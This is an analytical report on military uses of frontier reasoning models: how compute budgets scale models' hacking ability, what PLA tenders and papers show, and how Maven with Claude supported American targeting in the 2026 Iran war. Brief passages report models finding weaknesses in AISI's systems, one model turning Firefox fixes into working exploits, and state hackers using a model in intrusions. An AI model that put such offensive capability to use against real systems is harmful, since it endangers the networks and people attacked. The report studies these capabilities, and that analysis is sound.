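# Frontier reasoning models in war between peer powers: offensive and defensive uses

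## Reasoning models and the military tasks they could take on

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length in writing before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one in September 2024, and the strongest models of December 2026 all work this way. Armed forces could use them to break into an enemy's networks, plan operations, choose targets and speed up weapons research. The same abilities could help a defender find flaws in its own networks, keep supplies moving and organise its forces under attack. How much this would matter between powers of similar strength, such as the United States and China, is an open question that is hard to study because so much of the work is secret.

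### From chatbots to reasoning models

All language models start with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on huge amounts of text until it becomes good at predicting what comes next. Early chatbots answered questions more or less directly. For a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which they set problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics or programming, and reward correct results. The model learns to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

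The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced its interpretation of every line to fit. A reasoning system tested a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly settled on coffee. Longer chains of reasoning do not always help, and some wander or repeat themselves. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a web browser and memory, and let it take many steps towards a goal with little human help. Such a system is called an agent, and most of the military tasks discussed below would need one.

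Unlike a reasoning model, the AI that picks out a vehicle in a drone's video, or steers the drone over the last stretch towards it, does one job and cannot draft a plan or write software. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, distinguish such narrow tools from general systems that "plan, reason, and coordinate", but add that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised functions. Narrow guidance software can run on a chip aboard the drone, while a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, normally runs in a data centre. A headquarters that relies on a frontier model therefore normally needs a working link to the data centre.

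### Computing time at the moment of use

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the number of tokens used on a problem is a convenient measure of effort. An operator can use them on one long attempt, which leaves room to notice and fix mistakes, or on many separate attempts in the hope that one succeeds. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), dividing this effort well can let a smaller model beat a larger one on difficult problems, but the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

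The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much more models can do with a larger token budget. Its paper *More compute, more capability* gave models up to 50 million tokens for each of a set of small hacking exercises, up from 2.5 million in earlier tests. The longest task that the best models could finish four times in five, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, rose from an estimated 2 hours to roughly 14. Across hacking and software tasks, a task that would take a person twice as long needed between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and a model may fail a test only because it ran out of tokens.

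In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind part of that work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with computing budgets well above the usual ones. Newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so tests that cap computing can understate each generation by more than the last. The benefit varied by task, and on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within the normal budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work and least where feedback is late, noisy or missing. If that holds in war, extra computing should help hacking more than campaign planning, because an intrusion works or fails within minutes, whereas the results of a battle plan may take weeks to appear and the enemy will try to disguise them.

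All this makes a rival's strength hard to judge. A government that downloads a foreign model and tests it with little computing learns only a lower bound on its abilities. How much more the rival could get from the model depends on how much computing it is willing to use on a single problem, and states can use a great deal. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, cannot replace such tests. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this measure does not account for the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems.

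It is less clear how much a country gains from having more computing power than its enemy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to sharply diminishing returns from using more computing power when running a model, which would shrink the advantage of the side with more chips. That evidence dates from 2025, and the newer models in the AISI tests made better use of large computing budgets. Pruet and colleagues argue that in a contest the returns may come in jumps. Some situations contain a trap, a move that looks attractive for several steps and turns out badly only later, such as a rearrangement of supply routes. A side that can plan far enough ahead to see the bad outcome can set the trap for an enemy that can't. The logic is sound, but they don't measure how far ahead a side would need to plan in real operations, so their argument is a reason to watch for jumps but doesn't prove that they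 occur.

### What sets a peer conflict apart

A peer conflict is a war or armed crisis between states of comparable military and technical strength. For most of the past three decades, the United States has not seriously prepared for one. The foreword to *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the U.S. Army's main manual on how it fights, says the Army has used space and cyber tools for more than twenty years but never against an opponent able to contest them effectively. (A new edition came out in March 2025.) Against a weaker enemy, satellites keep working, headquarters are mostly safe and supplies arrive. The manual says commanders fighting a peer should expect constant observation, long-range strikes on command posts and depots, and attacks on troops before they leave home. It recommends deception and dispersion, among other measures, but notes that scattered forces are harder to command and supply.

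According to TRADOC's *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024), a study by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, China and Russia could contest land, sea, air, space and cyberspace at once. Precision weapons depend on satellites that an enemy can jam. Heavy fighting can use up the ammunition stocks of a corps or division, the Army's large field formations, in 72 to 96 hours. A fast victory against a near-peer close to its own borders is unlikely, according to a passage of the study quoted by Defense One (2024). Command posts will probably have to move further back, which would affect communications.

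These conditions make reasoning models more useful but also harder to rely on. A staff short of time, ammunition and reliable reports has more use for fast analysis than one that is winning comfortably. But jamming can cut the link to the data centre, and planted evidence can corrupt what goes into the model. The enemy also has its own models. An earlier Army forecast, *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, expected technology among peers to be "roughly equivalent", which would leave the advantage with the side that has better people and a better approach. In its later study, TRADOC assumed that revolutionary technological change was unlikely in the decade to 2034. That study was published about a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, and it is more useful for understanding the battlefield than for judging what such models might do there.

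### The same ability in attack and defence

The table lists six kinds of work. In it, a "course of action" is one complete option for carrying out a mission, and "battle management" means following a fight as it happens and assigning forces and weapons to it.

| Task | An offensive use | A defensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaking into an enemy's supply or command network | Breaking into one's own network first, to find its weak points |
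| Network defence | Studying a published repair to attack machines that still lack it | Spotting intruders and closing flaws |
| Planning | Drafting and comparing courses of action for an assault | Working out the enemy's likely moves and preparing for them |
| Battle management | Matching weapons to targets | Matching interceptors to incoming missiles |
| Logistics | Massing fuel and ammunition for an advance | Rerouting supplies after a strike on a port |
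| Science and engineering | Better sensors for hunting an enemy's submarines | Better sensors for guarding one's own coast |

In each row, the model does nearly the same work in both columns. AISI had several frontier models attack a copy of its own systems, and every one found weaknesses worth repairing. An intruder could have used the same list to plan an attack. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, which would have been as useful for an enemy to know as it was for the institute. Defensive work can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one downloadable model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

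Whether a task counts as offensive or defensive also depends on whether one considers the single action or the whole campaign. Interceptors that protect an invasion fleet are defensive weapons in an offensive campaign, and according to U.S. Army doctrine, commanders may defend in one area to free forces for an attack in another. Knowing that a rival has bought a model for logistics or air defence therefore reveals little about what the rival intends.

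### Who has which models in December 2026

The leading American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed. Customers send requests to the models, but the trained parameters, or weights, stay on servers that the company controls or approves. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone, including China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Pentagon, can download these open-weight models and run them on private machines.

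*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. These figures change with every release, and Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

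Other measures give different estimates of how far open models lag. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model, released in October, scored 55 on a related index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more accurate, because public questions can leak into training material. For general ability, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of some months. The lag in hacking, which is tested separately, may differ.

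These rankings omit much that matters to a military planner. Companies may hold stronger models that they have not released, as Raschka notes, and no public index covers models that a defence ministry has adapted in secret. An open-weight model may also be worth more in war than its score suggests, since its owner can modify it, run it on a closed network and keep using it if the developer objects. But running it at scale takes a lot of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments also track how fast a country can produce model output of a given quality and how long it would need to turn that capacity over to national purposes in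 an emergency. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Many of those serve civilian customers, and a rival with fewer chips but quicker access to them might do better in the first days of a crisis.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Procurement notices and military writings show what armed forces want, but seldom whether it works. The 2026 Iran war provides evidence from combat, including the use of language models in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, but Iran was not a peer of the United States. Companies have published cases of state hackers using their models, but these exclude hackers the companies did not catch. Tests on simulated networks, planning experiments and simulated crises allow careful comparison, but under artificial conditions. Formal models and strategic arguments can show what would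 follow from an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, found deep uncertainty about the effects of military AI and observed that much of the research concerned tactics or non-military subjects.

The public record contains no war between peers in which both sides used reasoning models. Such models are barely two years old, and wars between major powers are rare. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has produced the jamming, constant surveillance and heavy losses that American planners expect in a peer war, but it is a nuclear power's war against a much smaller neighbour, and it began more than two years before the first reasoning models appeared. Even in a peer war, both governments would have strong reasons to hide what their models had done, perhaps especially their failures.

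## What Chinese military documents say about planned uses

The PLA buys much of its software through public tenders, and its officers often write about how they hope to use AI. The official goal is "intelligentization", the last stage of a modernisation programme that began with better machines and then connected them through data networks. Tenders, patents and journal articles show which tasks the PLA wants to give to AI and what worries its experts.

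### The main studies

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a small OpenAI model to select the documents, translated them with the same model, and read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted AI for operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and for influencing opinion. Many requests sought ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, so the researchers think the PLA was largely trying out prototypes.

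The figure of 9,000 includes requests for anything that might support an AI system, such as specialised chips or data collection. The researchers did not count requests by task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The collection ends in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so it mostly shows what the PLA wanted before a strong Chinese reasoning model was available.

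The evidence on 2025 is more specific. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, identifies dozens of procurement documents, from a six-month period, in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of all purchases, since the procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen tenders that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

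Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, according to Cheung and Lau, but CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned firms still lead across AI purchases as a whole. Private suppliers may have been quicker to package a new model. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the biggest winners, sells the PLA computing hardware built mainly around Huawei's chips, so some of the apparent demand for DeepSeek is demand for hardware to run it.

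*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. The main theme was the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Officers, including a major general who wrote of "instant kills", hoped that AI would speed up these steps and combine information from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

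Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies. For faster battlefield decisions and groups of cooperating machines, they found only concepts in PLA publications and no evidence of working applications. They do mention a January 2026 state television broadcast about researchers who had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, an April 2026 news story reposted by 1001rss, reports that the PLA has also deployed an AI agent to advise battalion commanders. The story describes a simulated amphibious assault, so even if the report is accurate, it is evidence of use in training, not combat.

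### Planning and intelligence

The PLA wants help with decisions partly because it does not fully trust its officers. It calls their shortcomings the "five incapables", which include difficulty in judging a situation, understanding a superior's intentions and dealing with the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA sees AI partly as a way to compensate. In one request, the PLA asked for software that could predict how political events would develop, and in others it planned to feed such systems news, social media and business data. It also requested a way to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Language models are much better suited to predicting political events than to controlling aircraft.

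If Chinese leaders came to rely on forecasting software in a crisis, a model would interpret American signals before they did. The American government would need to consider how that model might interpret its decision to move a carrier to show resolve, or to hold one back to show restraint. Probasco and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

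In 2025, the PLA requested language models for both staff work and more ambitious projects. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes one unit's August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Most of these are office tasks that many companies already give to chatbots. In other documents, the PLA wanted DeepSeek for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles and for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

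Intelligence analysts have more to read than they can manage, and a model that summarises and translates could save them a lot of time. *Artificial Eyes*, published by the security company Recorded Future in June 2025, examines this use. A team that included PLA researchers had adapted Llama 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence from public sources. In a patent application from December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on reports from human agents, intercepted signals and satellite data as well as public sources. One contractor says it has supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources. Recorded Future advises scepticism about such statements because companies selling these tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

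### Finding targets

Most of the targeting requests in the CSET collection concern finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, improve torpedo homing, spot camouflaged people and work out satellite orbits. These are mainly jobs for narrow AI trained on images or sensor readings, though a reasoning model might help decide where to search or how to weigh conflicting reports. Cheung and Lau report that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have proposed a similar use in electronic warfare, where DeepSeek would combine data from radars, satellites and drones and suggest countermeasures to a commander.

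Some companies blur the difference between the two kinds of AI. Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, says that the model's chain of thought improves military planning and that DeepSeek can also help distinguish types of target. The planning claim is plausible, but the targeting claim is hard to reconcile with R1, which processes only text. Landship's systems go into vehicles made by Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled an unmanned vehicle, the P60, that reportedly runs on DeepSeek. How such systems work is secret, as Reuters notes, so DeepSeek's role in the P60 could be large or very small.

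Reuters also found a patent filing from Beihang University on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to respond to "low, slow, small" threats, meaning other drones and light aircraft. Like other air defences, such a swarm could also support an attack.

### Hacking and practice networks

The clearest request for a language model in cyber attack is a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province. The unit wanted a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The notice shows that by early 2025 part of the PLA wanted models that could carry out at least some of an attack. It does not prove that the unit planned to use DeepSeek against real targets, because an automated attacker on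 a practice network can train defenders as well as intruders. Chinese state hackers have since used an American model in real intrusions.

The earlier CSET collection contains many more requests for network defence. In one, the PLA asked for a platform that would search for intruders, lure them into decoy systems, trace them to their source and suggest how to respond. Other requests are harder to classify. The PLA wanted AI to test the strength of several kinds of encryption, apparently including MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. Such tests could help China secure its own networks, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may also be interested in decrypting old intercepted messages. Many of the cyber tenders never mention AI, but the researchers included those that involved collecting large amounts of data.

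### Logistics and hospitals

Logistics gets far more coverage in Chinese official media than weapons do. Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's army, navy and air force have all reported using AI in warehouses. Researchers have also proposed using AI to predict how much fuel aircraft will need, when equipment will fail and which units should receive supplies first. This could matter as much as faster targeting for a country that might have to supply an invasion across the Taiwan Strait. Specialists at the PLA's logistics engineering university argue that the speed of logistics limits large, rapid attacks. They also imagine humanoid robots that carry 3D printers to the front and make spare parts there, though they admit that power supply, movement and the reliability of the algorithms are still obstacles.

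Far less is known about plans for military hospitals. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of medical uses, and Probasco and colleagues deliberately left medical systems out of their collection, though they did find a request for a language model that would monitor the internet for early signs of a disease outbreak. Researchers have found little about hospitals mostly because of where they looked, so little can be inferred about what the PLA is doing.

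### Tianji and MilClaw

Some companies sell the PLA complete planning systems. DataExa, founded in Xiamen in 2014, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes it in detail, relying largely on the company's own material. Tianji answers military questions, plans missions, allocates forces, compiles intelligence and looks for ways to improve operations. Its versions range from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters. The largest appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips, few enough for a headquarters to run it on site without a link to a distant data centre.

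Tianji came out a year before the first prominent reasoning model, so the original version was probably closer to a chatbot. Customers can now combine it with DeepSeek. In March 2026, DataExa added MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw. Such an agent could in principle carry out a series of planning steps by itself, but there is no public test of how well MilClaw does this.

DataExa lists the PLA's army, navy, air force and rocket force as customers, along with the Strategic Support Force. The PLA dissolved that force in April 2024, so the list includes at least one former customer. China: Technosphere found a procurement document in which DataExa supplied a platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defense Technology. The document is better evidence of a sale than the customer list, but it doesn't show what the buyer did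 with the platform.

The company's material describes a regional command that uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport and a military academy that uses it to plan strikes on targets that may soon move. It also says a joint command centre cut the time for assessing threats, assigning targets and judging damage to eight seconds. Few weapons would reach their targets in that time, so the figure can only refer to the software's computing time or to a simulation. To judge damage in a real operation, staff would also have to wait for the strike, collect images of the result and decide whether the images were reliable.

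### Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds

In May 2025, Professor Fu Yanfang's team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 military scenarios, each with different terrain and forces, in 48 seconds. According to Reuters, the same task would take human planners 48 hours. The team's claim is often repeated, but Reuters could not verify it.

The university's own description is more modest. According to GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), the university says the AI automatically generates combat environments, force deployments and sequences of events. The headline of Global Times' *Chinese university unveils new DeepSeek-based simulated military scenario generator* (2025) also describes it as generating scenarios. Retellings exaggerated the achievement. Defensemirror.com's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate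 Military Scenarios* (2025) says the model could "simulate" 10,000 scenarios, and the headline of dev.ua's *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario generator* refers to 10,000 battles instead.

A scenario sets the starting conditions for a war game, and playing the game out is a separate task. GMT8 Press mentions another system, for simulation, that Fu's team built with several companies. It is based on AFSIM, an American framework for simulating military operations that Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, calls a common tool in the defence community. Such software calculates what happens when, say, a missile meets a radar, and it can do this without a language model. None of these accounts states that the AFSIM-based system played out all 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds.

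Even for writing scenarios, 10,000 in 48 seconds is suspiciously fast, at about 208 a second. If a reasoning model wrote 1,000 words of reasoning about each one, it would have to produce about 208,000 words a second. A large data centre could do that, but a university team probably didn't. More likely, the model prepared the scenario elements and ordinary software combined them. Ten options each for terrain, enemy deployment, friendly deployment and opening event give 10,000 combinations, which a laptop could list in under a second. This explanation fits the team's mention of a "multidimensional battlefield knowledge graph", a kind of database that stores facts and the links between them.

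The comparison with human planners is odd too. If they needed 48 hours for all 10,000 scenarios, they would finish one about every 17 seconds. The wording in GMT8 Press doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours covers all the scenarios or just one. A commander would care more about how many of the 10,000 were realistic and different enough to be worth studying than about how long they took, and none of the published accounts gives that number.

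### What Chinese officers and researchers doubt

Articles by PLA authors are often more cautious than the announcements, and have been for some time. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles the country's defence experts saw.

A lack of data is one of the most basic problems. China last fought a major war in 1979, and its forces have few realistic records of air combat or underwater operations to train AI systems on. According to Wang and colleagues, PLA researchers suggest collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples. Artificial data has a weakness in a war between peers, because it contains only the enemy behaviour that its designers thought of.

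PLA authors also doubt whether commanders would use the models well. They worry about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and about "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the options that the software offers. According to Recorded Future, a team with PLA members judged in 2024 that the language models of the time hallucinated too much for direct use in intelligence work. An enemy could make the problem worse with fake signals, maps and videos.

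The PLA hopes AI will make up for officers who struggle to judge a situation, but someone still has to judge whether the AI's advice is sound. Liu Kui, an instructor at an army command college, points out that a model cannot take responsibility for what it recommends, so users need to understand its limits and have clear lines of accountability. The proposed solution is mostly training, which takes years.

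Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy also criticise DeepSeek's models, according to Cheung and Lau. They consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles, and describe V3 as more compact but weaker at reasoning and prone to assigning targets too aggressively. The worry about aggressive targeting is serious, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, which suggests that some of the people writing about these models for the PLA do not know them well. Supporters also make doubtful claims. One paper puts DeepSeek at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, small enough for drones, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

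It is less clear how much the PLA worries about escalation. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or to AI systems acting outside human control, and suggest that these may be blind spots. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) examined about 370 articles from the PLA's official newspaper in 2023 and found mentions of both dangers. The two studies cover different years and mostly different publications, so these dangers may have received less attention later, or they may appear more in newspaper essays than in technical journals.

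### How much the records can prove

A tender shows that somebody in the PLA wanted something and had a budget for it, but not that a company delivered a working product or that soldiers used it. A patent application can describe a system that nobody has built. Public records also leave out classified programmes, which probably include the most important work on hacking, nuclear forces and war plans. They may overrepresent small experiments, because the PLA seems to publish some requests to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. There are some signs of real use, though. A senior designer involved in China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek.

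Outsiders can't easily check the CSET findings. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. Published papers can also be misread. In January 2024, the *South China Morning Post* cited one academic paper in reporting that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, including one from Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the paper described no experiment with Baidu's model and so was no evidence of a link between the company and the PLA.

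China may also publish some results for foreign readers. RUSI's *The Humble Brag* argues this about a Chinese war game whose designers gave interviews to an English-language newspaper, presumably with official approval. A claim to plan 3,600 times faster than a human staff could serve a similar purpose. These studies all concern China, so they give no basis for judging how Russia plans to use reasoning models.

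### The argument over chips

The procurement records have become part of an American dispute over chip exports. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022, but in December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license sales of the H200. In April 2026, as Congress considered tighter restrictions, McFaul and Bresnick argued that access to American chips helps the PLA both directly and indirectly. The PLA can buy the chips itself. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research that used DeepSeek and Qwen models. The PLA also uses models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, so, they argued, slowing those companies should also slow the PLA.

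Nvidia disagrees. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. A company spokesman told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips enable nothing new, and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree".

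The records show that the PLA has some interest in American chips, but not that it depends on them. Sixteen chips is a very small order, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate the scale of the PLA's use. Researchers may ask for Nvidia chips because they know the software, even when a Huawei machine would work.

The argument about models is stronger, because the tenders show that the PLA adopts what Chinese companies release. They don't show how much chip restrictions slow those companies. Limits on chip sales don't prevent Chinese developers from training their models on the output of American ones, a method called distillation. Nobody can take back the open-weight models that the PLA has already downloaded. Much of the work in the tenders, such as translation and drafting documents, does not need the strongest model. Restrictions would probably have more effect on military uses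 such as hacking, where a better model can succeed at tasks that a weaker one fails completely, but the public records contain the least information about those uses.

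## Language models in American targeting during the 2026 Iran war

The United States has already used a language model in a large war, whereas the Chinese records mostly describe what a military hopes to do with them. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces began an air and missile campaign against Iran. American staff picked and ranked targets with the Maven Smart System, which then included Anthropic's language model Claude. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the war still had no settled outcome nearly nine months after it began.

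### How Maven works

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to search drone video with software, because drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellites of one commercial company, Maxar. Google helped with the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

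In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven. Such systems can draw on drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Image-recognition software then searches the pictures for objects such as vehicles and draws a yellow box around each possible target. It also attaches a confidence score to each identification, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Analysts check the labels the software assigns.

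The results appear on one shared map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

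When a user selects a target, another program uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could hit it. An officer reviews the recommendation and either authorises the strike or passes the target to someone more senior. After the strike, staff use drone and satellite images to judge the damage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven can then process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

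### What Claude added

Image recognition, the shared map and the matching of weapons to targets all existed before Claude was added. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model until February 2025. CSIS and Klare identify the model used in the war only as Claude, so it is unclear how much step-by-step reasoning the staff used.

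The best-documented use of language models in American targeting is reading documents. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven's users. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, mentions assistants that answer questions about uploaded files and a tool that helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies. Slow approvals for sharing intelligence can hold up a coalition.

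Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, described more ambitious uses to the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven*. He said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. For example, image recognition might find similar trucks in forty pictures, and a language model could then help an analyst check whether the trucks tend to appear before missile launches.

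Accounts differ on whether Claude helped choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare writes that commanders could ask the combined system for lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. Albergotti's sources say that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The accounts may partly agree, because a language model's summary that makes a site look important can move it up a list even if other software or a person does the ranking.

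Journalists have also reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The capture took place on 3 January 2026, though CSIS dates it to February. Claude reportedly ran through a Palantir system that the journalists did not identify, and what Claude contributed is unknown.

### What the numbers measure

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
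|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour | Central Command | Targets hit, whatever software helped to find them |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour | The White House | The same, over a longer period |
| A fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models | An anonymous NGA official, in Manson's book | Speed of the targeting process, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition |
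| A cell of about 20 people matching one of more than 2,000 | An assessment of the U.S. Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS | Performance in an exercise, compared with the 2003 invasion of Iraq |

The Scarlet Dragon result is the most striking, but it can't be due to Claude, because the assessment covers exercises held before Palantir's announcement. The result is better evidence for the value of image recognition and a shared map. The comparison is also between an exercise and a real invasion, in which staff had to deal with confusion and an enemy.

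Only the fivefold figure isolates the contribution of language models, and it comes from one unnamed official. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Manson's book also says that the programme has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. American forces hit about a fifth as many on the first day in Iran. If the book's figure is right, Maven could process targets faster than the military could strike them, so speeding up the analysis further would not have produced many more strikes.

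The first-day total is also a poor measure of how quickly AI finds targets, because the United States probably chose many of them before the war. Albergotti reports that Central Command keeps a target list built up over decades. The size of the reported increase also depends on the baseline. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003. Measuring what Claude added would require comparing similar teams working with and without it, and the Pentagon has published no such comparison.

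### Human review at high speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school* reports that he also insisted that humans approved the strikes. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that targets were legitimate. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

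Many people can review targets at once, so a rate of 42 targets an hour, or one every 86 seconds, can still allow serious review. If 20 officers each handled separate targets, each would have almost 29 minutes per target. Military lawyers also examine the targets on the long-standing list, and reviewers normally check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. Rushed review is a greater danger with targets that appear during the fighting, such as mobile missile launchers, which may leave before a careful review ends.

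The strike count therefore doesn't show whether the review was adequate. The number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target and how often they rejected one would be more informative, but the Pentagon has not published these figures. Vision of Humanity mentions a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and suggests that Cooper confirmed the military had reached it. In the remark it quotes, Cooper said only that processes that once took hours or days now take seconds.

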